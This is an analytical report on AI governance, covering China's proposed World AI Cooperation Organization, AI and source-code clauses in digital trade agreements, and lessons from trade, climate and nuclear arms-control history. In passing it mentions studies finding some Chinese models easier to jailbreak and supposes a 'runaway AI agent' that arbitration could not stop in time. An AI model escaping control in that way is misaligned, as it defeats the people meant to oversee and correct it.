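Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure where WAICO stands among 15 AI bodies and texts. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, scored each on how open it is to members and on what it emphasises. For the second measure they rated the emphasis on each theme from 0 to 1 and calculated

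orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO's proposed design scored +2, compared with 0 for the UN's new Dialogue and Panel, −1 for the network of AI safety institutes and −2 for the EU's AI Act. Guey and colleagues concluded that no existing multilateral body combined universal membership with a focus on sovereignty and development.

The scores support this less well than the paper suggests. The formula adds three themes and subtracts two, so a text that fully endorsed all five would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics got that score, along with the highest scores for openness and attention to development. Guey and colleagues place it near the centre, yet they count the OECD principles, at −1, as clearly on the side of rights and safety. If +1 is as far from the middle as −1, UNESCO was already in the supposedly empty corner. WAICO would be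 new in a narrower sense, as a standing organisation that deals only with AI and has no values test for entry.

In June 2026, Guey and colleagues also gave the proposal one point out of five for its institutional arrangements. The agreement that governments signed a month later provides, on paper, for everything the researchers had looked for, including a secretariat, a budget and voting rules.

### Do the bilateral agreements recruit members?

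Brazil and Laos signed AI agreements with China and then became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for public-service management and innovation, attended the signing, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By August, all nine states in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's AI declaration and seven members of ASEAN had joined.

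The dates make it hard to show that China used its bilateral agreements to recruit members for WAICO. Laos signed five months before Li proposed the organisation and Brazil signed three weeks before, so neither government could have been responding to a public invitation. China may already have had WAICO in mind when it dealt with Brazil, but countries on good terms with China would be likely to sign a bilateral agreement and join WAICO anyway. France is an exception, as it has a detailed AI declaration with China but was not among the 37 members.

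Influence may run from the organisation back to the bilateral work. Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a "container" for AI activities that China already carries out bilaterally, in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava. At the launch, Xi offered seminars, cooperation centres with other regions and a weather-warning system that uses AI, all of which fit that description. He also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This pledge is substantive because anyone can count the trainees, but it is small. If China gave all the places to the other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year.

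Open models are a weaker reason to join WAICO, because anyone can download them without being a member. Chinese companies have released increasingly capable ones, and the economist Alicia García Herrero, also writing for CEIAS, sees this as a strategy to make them the global default. She doubts that the strategy is profitable, since a company can hardly charge much for a model that everyone has. If the releases slowed for lack of profit, WAICO's listed functions would not oblige the companies to continue.

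### What the Chinese and American texts say about the UN

On paper the difference between the two countries' agreements is large.

| Text | Wider bodies or texts mentioned |
|---|---|
| China–France declaration, 2024 | UN Charter, UN advisory body on AI, UNESCO recommendation, Bletchley Declaration |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | UN Charter, UN work on AI governance |
| US–EU roadmap, 2022 | OECD, ISO, IEEE, WTO principles |
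| US–UK testing memorandum, 2024 (British summary) | None by name |
| US–UK technology deal, 2025 (AI section) | None |
| Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | None |

China's agreements name the UN partly because China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, which makes the UN the obvious forum to name with almost any partner. Membership also affected France's choices. Four months after his declaration with Xi, Macron signed one with Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, that based their cooperation on "shared values" and tied it to Canada's coming presidency of the G7 and the summit in Paris (Government of Canada, 2024).

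The kind of document also matters. The declaration with France states the political views of two presidents, while the US–UK memorandum is a work plan for two testing bodies. China's closest equivalents to a work plan are its agreements on the centres in Brazil and Laos, and the goals announced for those centres do not mention the UN either. The American position has also changed. In 2024 the United States sponsored a UN resolution on AI that China supported, so a general preference for chosen partners describes the second Trump administration better than the country as a whole.

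WAICO is harder to reconcile with China's position on the UN. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and SESEC lists support for the UN as one of WAICO's three priorities. But WAICO is independent of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026) and will be based in Shanghai. Its plans to coordinate rules and build capacity overlap with existing UN discussions. China's choice to pursue a new treaty suggests that it does not consider the UN sufficient.

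Still, WAICO does not so far substitute for the UN. China backed a central role for the UN at the Security Council in 2025, and has not refused to take up any of WAICO's subjects in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, described that group as a way to shape an alternative to a UN initiative, while Chinese officials have said that WAICO is not meant as such an alternative. The officials' statements prove little on their own, but China's conduct at the UN has so far been consistent with them.

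Magliveras thinks WAICO's work could eventually feed into the UN. He argues that the UN's bodies cannot produce binding rules on AI, and that if WAICO produced them first, participants in the Dialogue would find them hard to ignore. That seems a long way off, because the functions he lists for WAICO are aligning and coordinating rules, not making them. A more modest sign of WAICO's influence at the UN would be a proposal that its members prepared together and brought to the Dialogue in New York in May 2027. WAICO's members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, and Blablová expects them to give China a lasting base of support for its positions there. That could help the UN reach agreement or deepen its divisions, depending on what China asks of them.

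### China's account and its critics

Xi described WAICO at the launch as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the official account, a few rich countries hold the technology and write the rules, and WAICO gives the others access and a voice. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) places this account in the context of tightening American controls on exports of chips and model weights, which Beijing presents as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. Guterres seemed sympathetic, calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023 and telling the conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. His presence lent the organisation some of the UN's standing, though WAICO is not part of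 the UN.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, interprets the same events very differently. He argues in the CEIAS collection that Beijing uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership, and that its model of governance leaves states unconstrained by human rights law. WAICO could matter without replacing any existing forum, by training officials, setting standards and building networks until Chinese approaches seemed like normal practice. Members could then promote those approaches elsewhere.

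Caster also says that China supports the parts of the UN's digital work in which governments decide among themselves, and is less supportive of those that give companies, engineers and civil society a real role, such as the Internet Governance Forum. If he is right, Beijing's support for the UN is sincere but selective. Only states can be members of WAICO, which reflects the same preference.

His wider prediction depends on WAICO becoming active, and he concedes that China's leadership on AI governance is so far "more aspirational than impactful". SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or a route for standards written in China. It likens WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Blablová expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. If so, the centres in Vientiane and Brazil may matter more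 than the Council's votes. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than Western ones, and she thinks the many countries that use them would benefit if WAICO pressed for better safety tests.

### Governments that sign with both

Several of WAICO's members also work with the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica around the time of its June 2026 summit and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Kenya and the United States were both founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, and Kenya later became a founding member of WAICO.

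Such governments have practical reasons to join both. WAICO offers them training and a vote in the Council, while the American side has the most advanced models and chips. The RCC, a communications body whose members include Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, welcomed WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as a step towards rules that also suit countries still building their digital capacity. Blablová adds that Washington's abrupt policy changes on foreign access to models may make China look like the steadier partner.

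A country can easily belong to both while the texts require so little of their members. The original Pax Silica declaration included a condition about "countries or entities of concern", which would have been awkward for a government that also wanted a Chinese AI centre. The later version omits that condition.

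## AI clauses in trade and digital economy agreements

Most AI agreements between pairs or small groups of governments are easy to sign because they are not binding. Trade agreements are the main exception. They are treaties, usually with a procedure for settling disputes, and since 2020 a few have included an article on AI. Some are digital economy agreements, a newer type of treaty that covers data transfers, electronic invoices and digital identities rather than tariffs on goods. The AI articles require little more than a memorandum would. The treaties' articles on source code, the instructions programmers write for software, can restrict governments much more and could affect how a regulator inspects an AI system.

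### What the AI articles require

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020, and South Korea joined later. The founders wanted it to shape global norms, according to *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*. The AI article in the official text (*Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry) has four short paragraphs. In the first two, the parties "recognise" that AI is spreading and that ethical frameworks for it matter, and "acknowledge" the benefits of aligning those frameworks internationally. In the third, they "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. In the fourth, they "shall endeavour to take into consideration" internationally recognised principles, including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred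 values.

"Endeavour" legally requires the parties only to make an effort. A government that looked at what other countries had done and then published a voluntary guide for companies would probably comply. The four values also appear in the OECD's AI principles, but the article does not name the OECD or any other source, so readers cannot tell which text the parties should consider.

Dispute settlement formally applies to this article. One party can ask another for consultations and, if they find no solution within 60 days, can request a tribunal of three arbitrators. The tribunal has 150 days to write an initial report and another 30 to finish it. A government that loses should then correct the breach, normally within 15 months, so a contested case could take about two years. To win, the complaining government would have to show that the other had not tried to promote responsible AI, and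 a trade ministry seems to have little reason to bring such a case.

Under DEPA, a government can go to arbitration over the AI article, in which the parties promise to try to promote AI ethics, but not over four articles with much firmer wording. These four cover equal treatment of digital products, cryptography, cross-border data transfers and the location of computers. In each, the parties "affirm their level of commitments", so they presumably meant to enforce these commitments through the agreements where they first made them.

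Singapore and Australia signed their digital economy agreement in August 2020, two months after DEPA, replacing the e-commerce chapter of their 2003 free trade agreement. The AI article, as given in the *Australia-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, goes slightly further than DEPA's. The two governments "shall cooperate" by sharing research and industry practices, promoting responsible use and encouraging commercial links. But they do this "in accordance with their respective relevant policies", so either side can do as little as its own policies require. They need only "endeavour" to promote governance frameworks through "relevant regional and international fora", and the article names neither these forums nor the international principles they should consider. The free trade agreement's dispute chapter probably covers the AI article,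 since nothing in the article exempts it and the chapter applies to at least two other digital articles.

The two countries also signed seven memoranda between their agencies, including one on AI, to set out practical cooperation (Australian Government, 2020). They chose these looser texts for that work even though a binding treaty was available.

The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore has no article on AI. In the published text, *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the parties "affirm" their Digital Partnership, a separate initiative from 2023, as the key framework for cooperation on AI. The treaty is covered by dispute settlement, but it cites no AI principles and contains no enforceable promise to cooperate on AI. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the aims that can justify restricting data transfers or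 demanding source code. That footnote may matter more in practice than the AI articles in the other two treaties, because a regulator could rely on it in a dispute.

British agreements refer more clearly to international bodies. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found that Britain's free trade agreement with New Zealand names the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and that its digital agreement with Singapore also mentions the Global Partnership. Both agreements encourage a risk-based approach to AI. Their wording is no stronger, though. In the general cooperation article of the UK government's *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), the parties "shall endeavour to cooperate".

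### How many agreements mention AI

By November 2023, 214 trade agreements had provisions on digital trade, but Li and Tanita found only five with provisions specifically on AI. Singapore was a party to four of them, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) and its agreements with Australia, Britain and South Korea. The fifth was between Britain and New Zealand. The AI provisions were about 150 to 350 words long, and none defined AI. Li and Tanita describe the commitments as flexible and soft.

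Negotiators have copied the general form of the AI article from one agreement to another. Singapore's agreement with South Korea, for example, recognises the importance of AI in exactly the same words as its agreement with Australia. However, none of the other four agreements repeats the most specific part of DEPA's article, its list of explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values.

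Later counts are higher but use different definitions. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, report that 18 agreements in a database run by UNESCAP, the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, provide for AI "to some extent". They also cite a WTO estimate that 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision in October 2025. They call the 2019 China–Mauritius agreement one of the earliest to mention AI and say the Singapore–Australia agreement had the first separate AI article, although DEPA was signed earlier.

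Khorana and Mahate examined 16 agreements involving 50 countries and built an index of how broad and deep their "AI-relevant" rules are. The index covers data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. All of these affect AI developers, who need data and computers, but an agreement could contain many such "AI provisions" and score well without any promise about how governments or companies should use AI. None of these studies suggests that binding rules on AI safety are common in trade agreements.

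### Bans on demanding source code

The United States was the early promoter of source-code clauses. Its companies objected to governments that made them hand over software or source code to do business, and American negotiators called the resulting digital trade rules a "gold standard", according to *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*. The companies' worry was reasonable, since a government that obtains a company's code could pass it to a local competitor.

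DEPA has no general source-code article. Its cryptography article stops governments from demanding encryption keys and related design details, but that would rarely hinder an AI inspection. The other two treaties generally ban governments from demanding source code, with exceptions.

| | Singapore–Australia, 2020 | EU–Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments may not do | Demand source code as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same, and also as a condition of export |
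| Who may still demand code | Government agencies, regulators and courts | Regulators, law enforcement, courts, and official bodies that check whether products meet legal requirements |
| For what purpose | An investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or legal proceeding | Similar purposes, to enforce laws with a legitimate aim such as safe AI |
| When | Not specified | Before or after import or sale |
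| Algorithms | The ban can extend to them later | Not mentioned |

In both treaties, the regulator must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure.

The Singapore–Australia ban can widen without the two governments renegotiating the treaty. If both later accept, in any other agreements, a ban on demanding algorithms "expressed in source code", the same protection and its exceptions automatically apply between them. The AI article has no similar mechanism to strengthen it when the two countries accept tougher safety duties elsewhere.

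Both bans protect only software that a person or company of the other party owns. Since most frontier models belong to American and Chinese companies, neither treaty would usually protect them unless a subsidiary in the partner country owned them. A regulator writing a rule for all developers would still have to take the treaty into account, because the rule would also apply to companies that the treaty protects.

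### A worked example: inspecting a hospital model

Suppose a Singaporean company sells private hospitals in Australia a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a regulator hears that the model ranks older patients too low. The regulator can start by testing the model on invented patient records that differ only in age and comparing the ranks. This test does not require source code, so the ban does not apply.

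If the results look bad, the regulator can demand the source code to investigate why. The treaty expressly allows this, provided that the regulator keeps the code secure. The code might show that the developer had added a rule about age. But much of a modern AI model's behaviour comes from the weights it learned in training, and the code that runs the model may reveal little about them.

The regulator might therefore ask for the weights and the training data as well. Kushe and Mugdha point out that source-code clauses do not mention model weights. The regulator could argue that weights are not source code because no programmer wrote them, while the company could reply that they are part of the software. The argument matters little in this case, because if the ban covered the weights, the exception for investigations would too.

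Australia's position would be less certain if it passed a law requiring every developer of medical AI to submit its source code before selling a product. The ban forbids such a condition of sale, and the text does not settle whether the exception would allow it. Australia could argue that the check is an "examination" and so falls under the exception. Singapore could answer that the exception covers particular inquiries, and that allowing a routine demand on every developer would leave the ban with no effect.

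Australia would have a second defence under the treaty's general exceptions, which come from WTO law and allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. It would then have to justify its need for the code itself. Singapore could suggest a less restrictive method, such as testing the model without seeing its code, and that would be a good answer for many AI risks.

Under the EU–Singapore treaty, a European regulator in the same position would have a much easier case. The treaty lets regulators, and the bodies that check products against legal requirements, demand code before a sale. The drafters probably had the AI Act's pre-sale checks on high-risk systems in mind. If the hospitals were public, Australia would also have a simpler option. The Singapore–Australia digital chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a public buyer could make access to the code a term of the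 contract.

### Are the exceptions enough?

Critics object that these clauses treat oversight as an exception to secrecy. A regulator has to justify its demand under a list of exceptions that trade negotiators wrote, perhaps years before anyone knew what inspectors would need to see. If the other government complains, trade arbitrators decide whether the demand was justified. The possibility of a dispute might also lead a cautious ministry to weaken a law before proposing it. The exceptions mostly help public authorities, so a university team or a patients' group could not use them to inspect the hospital model unless the state had given it official powers.

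The United States came to share some of these doubts. The Financial Times' *Why AI and data might not belong in trade deals* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the country dropped its earlier position in digital trade talks at the WTO, arguing that the right to regulate mattered more than the free movement of data. The article compared the new position to the EU's long-held view that governments should not bargain away their ability to regulate privacy in trade deals.

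Brookings (2023) counters that the clauses on data and source code include exceptions that let governments pursue legitimate aims such as consumer protection and privacy. It also counts protection from source-code demands among the commitments that improve access to AI. A company may be more willing to sell a model abroad if it does not have to hand over its code first, which would benefit customers in smaller countries.

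The exceptions are good enough for a regulator investigating a particular product, and regulators should rarely need one to test a model from the outside. They are less reliable for routine checks before sale, at least under the Singapore–Australia wording. The critics are right that this uncertainty is harmful, but the EU–Singapore text shows that negotiators can remove most of the uncertainty with a few words about timing and purpose. They could also state that the ban does not stop regulators from demanding weights, safety documents or test records, since leaving this to arbitrators would be risky for both sides.

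### ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement

The largest new agreement of this kind is ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement. ASEAN members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in September 2023 (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It is the group's first stand-alone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, and it covers AI. It will replace ASEAN's 2019 e-commerce agreement when it enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

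It is not yet clear how much the agreement requires on AI. In 2025 the ITU expected it to be the first trade pact to require shared AI testbeds and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. That would be a much stronger commitment than any in the AI articles of DEPA or the Singapore–Australia agreement. But the ITU wrote this before negotiations ended, and Cepeda's report of the signing mentions neither testbeds nor safeguards. *ASEAN member states conclude negotiations on landmark Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, lists AI and source-code protection among the emerging areas the agreement addresses but does not describe the terms. Until governments put the rules into practice, the ITU's description is best treated as a forecast.

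The first projects also suggest that AI is not the priority. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that they could include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. Governments that are ready can start a project and let others join later, which Gan presented as a way to avoid moving at the pace of the slowest member. This would suit AI testing, since Singapore already has a safety institute with experience of joint tests, but it could also leave the region with several different standards for years.

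### Trade agreements as the main route to AI rules

Kushe and Mugdha want trade agreements to become "the new laboratories of AI governance". They argue that a global AI treaty is improbable because the United States, the EU and China disagree about regulation, but that governments still negotiate trade deals. Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, trade experts at UNESCAP, make a milder case in *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*. They see the growing number of AI provisions as a promising way for governments to cooperate on safety.

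Kushe and Mugdha's proposal goes well beyond current practice. Each agreement would define terms such as "high-risk AI system" and set a timetable for turning "shall endeavour" clauses into binding duties. A joint committee could update the technical rules and carry out audits. Governments would have to notify each other of safety incidents and, except in urgent security cases, of new export controls on chips. Partners with less developed AI industries would get access to data and computing power, which might give them a reason to accept stricter rules.

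Trade agreements come with committees, contact points and arbitration, so governments would not need to build new institutions for AI. They also cover many subjects, which lets a country accept an unwelcome AI rule in return for something it wants elsewhere. But tying AI to other subjects can also expose AI cooperation to unrelated disputes, as the trade terms attached to the UK–US technology deal showed.

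The weak record is the main reason for doubt. Governments already had binding treaties and tribunals, yet in their AI clauses they agreed only to "recognise" and "endeavour". This suggests that the obstacle is a lack of agreement on what to require, which a change of forum would not solve. Trade arbitrators also judge whether a measure breaks the agreement, often by restricting trade too much. That is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe, and a process that can take two years is too slow to stop a runaway AI agent.

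Another problem is that rules between Singapore and its partners cover few of the companies that build frontier models. The United States has done less to drive digital trade rules since 2021, when the president's special authority to negotiate trade deals expired, according to *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*. Agreements without the United States or China could still set conditions for selling American and Chinese models in the members' markets, but small markets would have limited influence.

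The existing agreements are not a substitute for wider forums. Kushe and Mugdha themselves deny that trade deals can replace multilateralism, and hope that they will prepare the ground for a later global framework. The British agreements refer to the OECD or the Global Partnership, but their soft AI articles give those bodies little new to build on. The source-code bans could undercut a wider agreement if it one day required routine inspection of code before release. Such a requirement would conflict with the treaty between Australia and Singapore, and much less with the one between the EU and Singapore.

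Trade agreements would be more useful for spreading rules that experts have already developed elsewhere. The EU and Singapore already promise to try to use mutual recognition arrangements for product checks. If an international standards body adopted a reliable test for AI systems, a trade agreement could require each country to accept results from the other's laboratories. Developers would save the cost of a second test, and both governments would have a commercial reason to keep the common standard.

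## Evidence from trade, climate and arms control on whether small groups help wider agreement

A small-group agreement can make a government more or less likely to join a wider one. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a wide agreement would bring a state benefits of 10, but changing its laws and training inspectors would impose a burden of 4. The net gain is 6, so the state joins if its alternative is no agreement. If a small-group deal already gives it 7, it stays out. But the small group may also have developed shared methods, such as tests that the wide agreement would require anyway. If those methods reduce the burden of joining to 1, the net gain rises to 9 and the state joins.

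| Situation | Total if it joins | Total if it stays out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No small deal | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 | Joins |
| Small deal worth 7, which it must give up | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 | Stays out |
| The same deal, but shared methods cut the cost to 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 7 | Joins |
| Small deal worth 7, which it can keep | 7 + 10 − 4 = 13 | 7 | Joins |

The first three rows assume that a state loses the gain from the small agreement when it joins the wide one. If it can keep both, and the two offer different things, it joins even at the higher cost. But suppose the small agreement already provides 7 of the 10 units of benefit that the wide one offers. Joining then adds 3 and costs 4, so the state stays out even though it could keep the small agreement. At a cost of 1 it would join. A chip deal could undercut UN rules in this way even if nothing in its text opposes them.

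### Building blocks or stumbling blocks

Economists have studied this problem longest in trade. In 1991 Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade deals are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" on the way to free trade among all members of the GATT, the trade treaty that preceded the WTO. The question was urgent because the GATT's Uruguay Round of negotiations had broken down the previous December, while the North American countries were making deals among themselves. Larry Summers answered that regional deals were as likely to speed up general liberalisation as to slow it down. Baldwin (2008), in *Big-Think Regionalism*, judged that Summers was closer to the truth, since the Uruguay Round finished in 1994. The round might have finished sooner without the regional deals, though. Bhagwati (2013), in *Dawn of a New System*, still worried that the world trading system could break up into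 regional agreements.

In theory, small trade deals can either help or hinder wider agreement. *Regional Trade Agreements* (Freund and Ornelas 2009), a survey of the research, describes models in which the industries that gain from a small deal come to oppose a wider one. For example, a bilateral deal can bring new customers to carmakers in one country and steelmakers in the other while still sheltering both from the rest of the world. Both might have accepted worldwide free trade before the deal, but now they would lose by it. In another model, companies invest in serving their regional partners, so they have less use for a wider deal when it is offered. But a regional deal can also hurt outsiders enough to make them want to join, and each new member adds to the pressure on those still outside. This process leads towards general free trade only if the group admits newcomers.

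*Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (Limão, 2006) tested whether regional deals held back wider tariff cuts by comparing, product by product, the cuts that the United States agreed to in the Uruguay Round. If the deals were stumbling blocks, the cuts should have been smaller on goods that the country already imported on special terms from preferential partners. Comparing products within one country helps because a general change in American trade policy would affect both groups alike. However, partners may have sought special terms for exactly the goods on which they expected American tariffs to stay high. Limão partly addressed this by using information on what the partners exported before the tariffs changed. The study found that the deals were a stumbling block, and that without them the United States would have cut its multilateral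 tariffs by twice as much.

Limão's explanation is that a preference is worth something only while competitors still pay the tariff. Large economies often grant preferences in return for help with other matters, such as drug control or labour standards. If they then cut the tariff for everyone, the partner loses its advantage and has less reason to help. Karacaovali and Limão (2008), in *The Clash of Liberalizations*, found the same pattern in the EU, which cut tariffs almost twice as much on goods outside its preferential deals as on goods within them. The effect disappeared for countries that joined the EU itself. The paper's model had predicted this exception, because the EU can compensate a member for a lost advantage with cash.

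Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, found the opposite in Latin America. They tracked tariffs in 100 industries in ten countries from 1990 to 2001. In free trade areas, where each member sets its own tariffs on outsiders, countries that lowered a tariff for a regional partner tended to lower it for outsiders too. A country that charged outsiders the sample average of 15 per cent and let a partner's goods in free would tend to cut the outside rate by more than three percentage points. In customs unions, whose members share one external tariff, lower tariffs for partners had no clear effect on the rate for outsiders.

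A hypothetical example shows why a government that has signed a regional trade deal might then lower its tariffs on other countries too. An outsider sells a machine for 100, and a 15 per cent tariff raises the price to 115. A less efficient partner country sells the same machine for 110 and, after the regional deal, pays no tariff. Buyers switch to the partner, which economists call "trade diversion". The buyers save 5, but the treasury loses 15 in tariff revenue, so the country is 10 worse off. If the government cuts the outside tariff to 8 per cent, the outsider's machine costs 108 and buyers return to the cheaper producer.

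Estevadeordal and colleagues tried to rule out that some industries were simply easier to open to partners and outsiders alike. A general push for openness should have had the same effect in customs unions as in free trade areas, but the effects differed. The effect was also larger where the regional partner was an important supplier, which is consistent with the trade diversion explanation. But when the economist Crivelli reanalyzed the data to account for industry-wide changes in each year, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, though it remained for goods with initially high tariffs.

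Both results can be right. Freund and Ornelas point out that Latin American tariffs were high, which made trade diversion expensive, while American and European tariffs were already low. The motives for the deals also differed, because developing countries mostly exchange market access with each other and do not offer trade preferences in return for cooperation on drugs. Limão also examined what a government promised in a worldwide negotiation, while the Latin American study looked at tariff cuts that governments mostly made on their own.

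Later evidence tends to support the building-block view, though the effect is small. *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs* (Kuenzel and Sharma, 2021) used worldwide data from 2000 to 2011. It found that when the share of a product's imports from preferential partners rose by 10 percentage points, the tariff on outsiders fell by about 0.4 points. This held in rich and poor countries and in large and small ones, but again not in customs unions. Deals that covered more subjects had a stronger effect. The average share rose by about 10 points over the period, so the typical tariff would have fallen by less than half a point. Because governments did not complete a worldwide round of tariff cuts in those years, the study could not repeat Limão's test. Freund and Ornelas had concluded in 2009 that nobody had properly tested whether regional deals undermine the multilateral system itself.

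In AI, early access to a model or priority in the queue for chips resembles a tariff preference because it loses some of its value once everyone has it. Members of a supply group therefore have a reason to resist general rules on access. A shared testing method, by contrast, becomes more useful with each new country that adopts it. On this reasoning, the network of safety institutes is more likely than Pax Silica to lead to wider agreements, though neither has a clause about them.

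### The 2014 climate announcement and the Paris Agreement

The best-known case of two governments making a global agreement easier to reach comes from climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits only for developed countries. The United States refused to ratify it, in large part because China had no limit, and China argued that the countries that had grown rich on fossil fuels should act first. By 2014 the two countries were the world's largest emitters, and UN negotiators had until the end of 2015 to agree on a treaty that would apply to all countries.

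On 12 November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national climate targets together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and planned to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The announcement was not binding, but it included numbers and dates and named the agreement both governments wanted to reach in Paris.

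Wording from the US–China announcement then moved into the UN texts. The two presidents had written that the new agreement should reflect countries' differing responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances", a phrase that loosened Kyoto's fixed division between developed and developing countries. UN negotiators in Lima used the phrase a month later, and it appears in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement with one word added. This is much better evidence that a small-group agreement shaped a wider one than anything connecting the US–EU Trade and Technology Council to the G7's Hiroshima code. The two governments also helped to bring the Paris Agreement into force. It needed 55 parties that produced 55 per cent of global emissions, and China and the United States, which together produced about 38 per cent, joined on the same day in September 2016.

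It is harder to say whether Paris would have failed without Obama and Xi's joint announcement in Beijing. UN negotiators had already chosen the basic method at Warsaw in 2013, when they invited every country to prepare its own national contribution. EU leaders had agreed on their target three weeks before the announcement. Obama and Xi may also have each decided to support a deal in Paris before making the announcement, in which case those decisions mattered more than the joint text. A single case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

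At the Copenhagen summit of 2009, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of an accord among themselves in the last hours. Several countries excluded from the talks objected, and the full conference merely "took note" of the text, though governments adopted much of its content a year later in Cancún. This case and the Beijing announcement suggest that timing matters, since other governments had 13 months to respond to the announcement but almost no time at Copenhagen.

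Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without Senate approval. Countries must submit pledges and report on them, but they have few other legal duties. The United States has since left the agreement twice. A deal between two powerful governments can thus make a wide agreement possible while limiting what it requires of other countries.

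### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of a global treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite being rivals. The UN General Assembly called in 1961 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and from 1962 the two countries co-chaired an 18-country disarmament committee in Geneva. The United States presented a draft treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented its own in September. They disagreed mainly about NATO. The United States was considering a nuclear force shared with its allies, and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would deny West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

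The two governments settled this in private talks, after the Americans had lost interest in the shared force. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts to the committee. Both drafts left one article blank because the governments had not yet agreed on who would inspect civilian nuclear plants. In January 1968 they submitted new identical drafts that included the missing article. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty that June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

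Other countries did change the text. The drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and countries without nuclear weapons objected that they alone would be giving something up. The final treaty obliges every party to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith". It also contains stronger language on access to peaceful nuclear technology, which Mexico had pressed for. These were real gains, but the treaty still allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. India refused to sign because of this inequality, and France and China stayed out until 1992.

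The matching drafts are a clearer case of a small-group agreement feeding into a wider one than the climate announcement, because the two powers' text became the treaty. But they are weaker evidence about AI than they might seem. Washington and Moscow were rivals, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, and the treaty put most of the new restraint on those countries. The United States and China might find it similarly easy to agree on keeping powerful models from criminals or third countries, but they would find it much harder to agree on restraining each other. The committee in Geneva also mattered, because the two powers could bring their text there and other countries had a chance to amend it.

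### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

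American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow why, so that the Soviets would not mistake the flights for an attack. The hotline addressed the danger that one government would misread what the other was doing, but it did not settle the war or limit either side's weapons.

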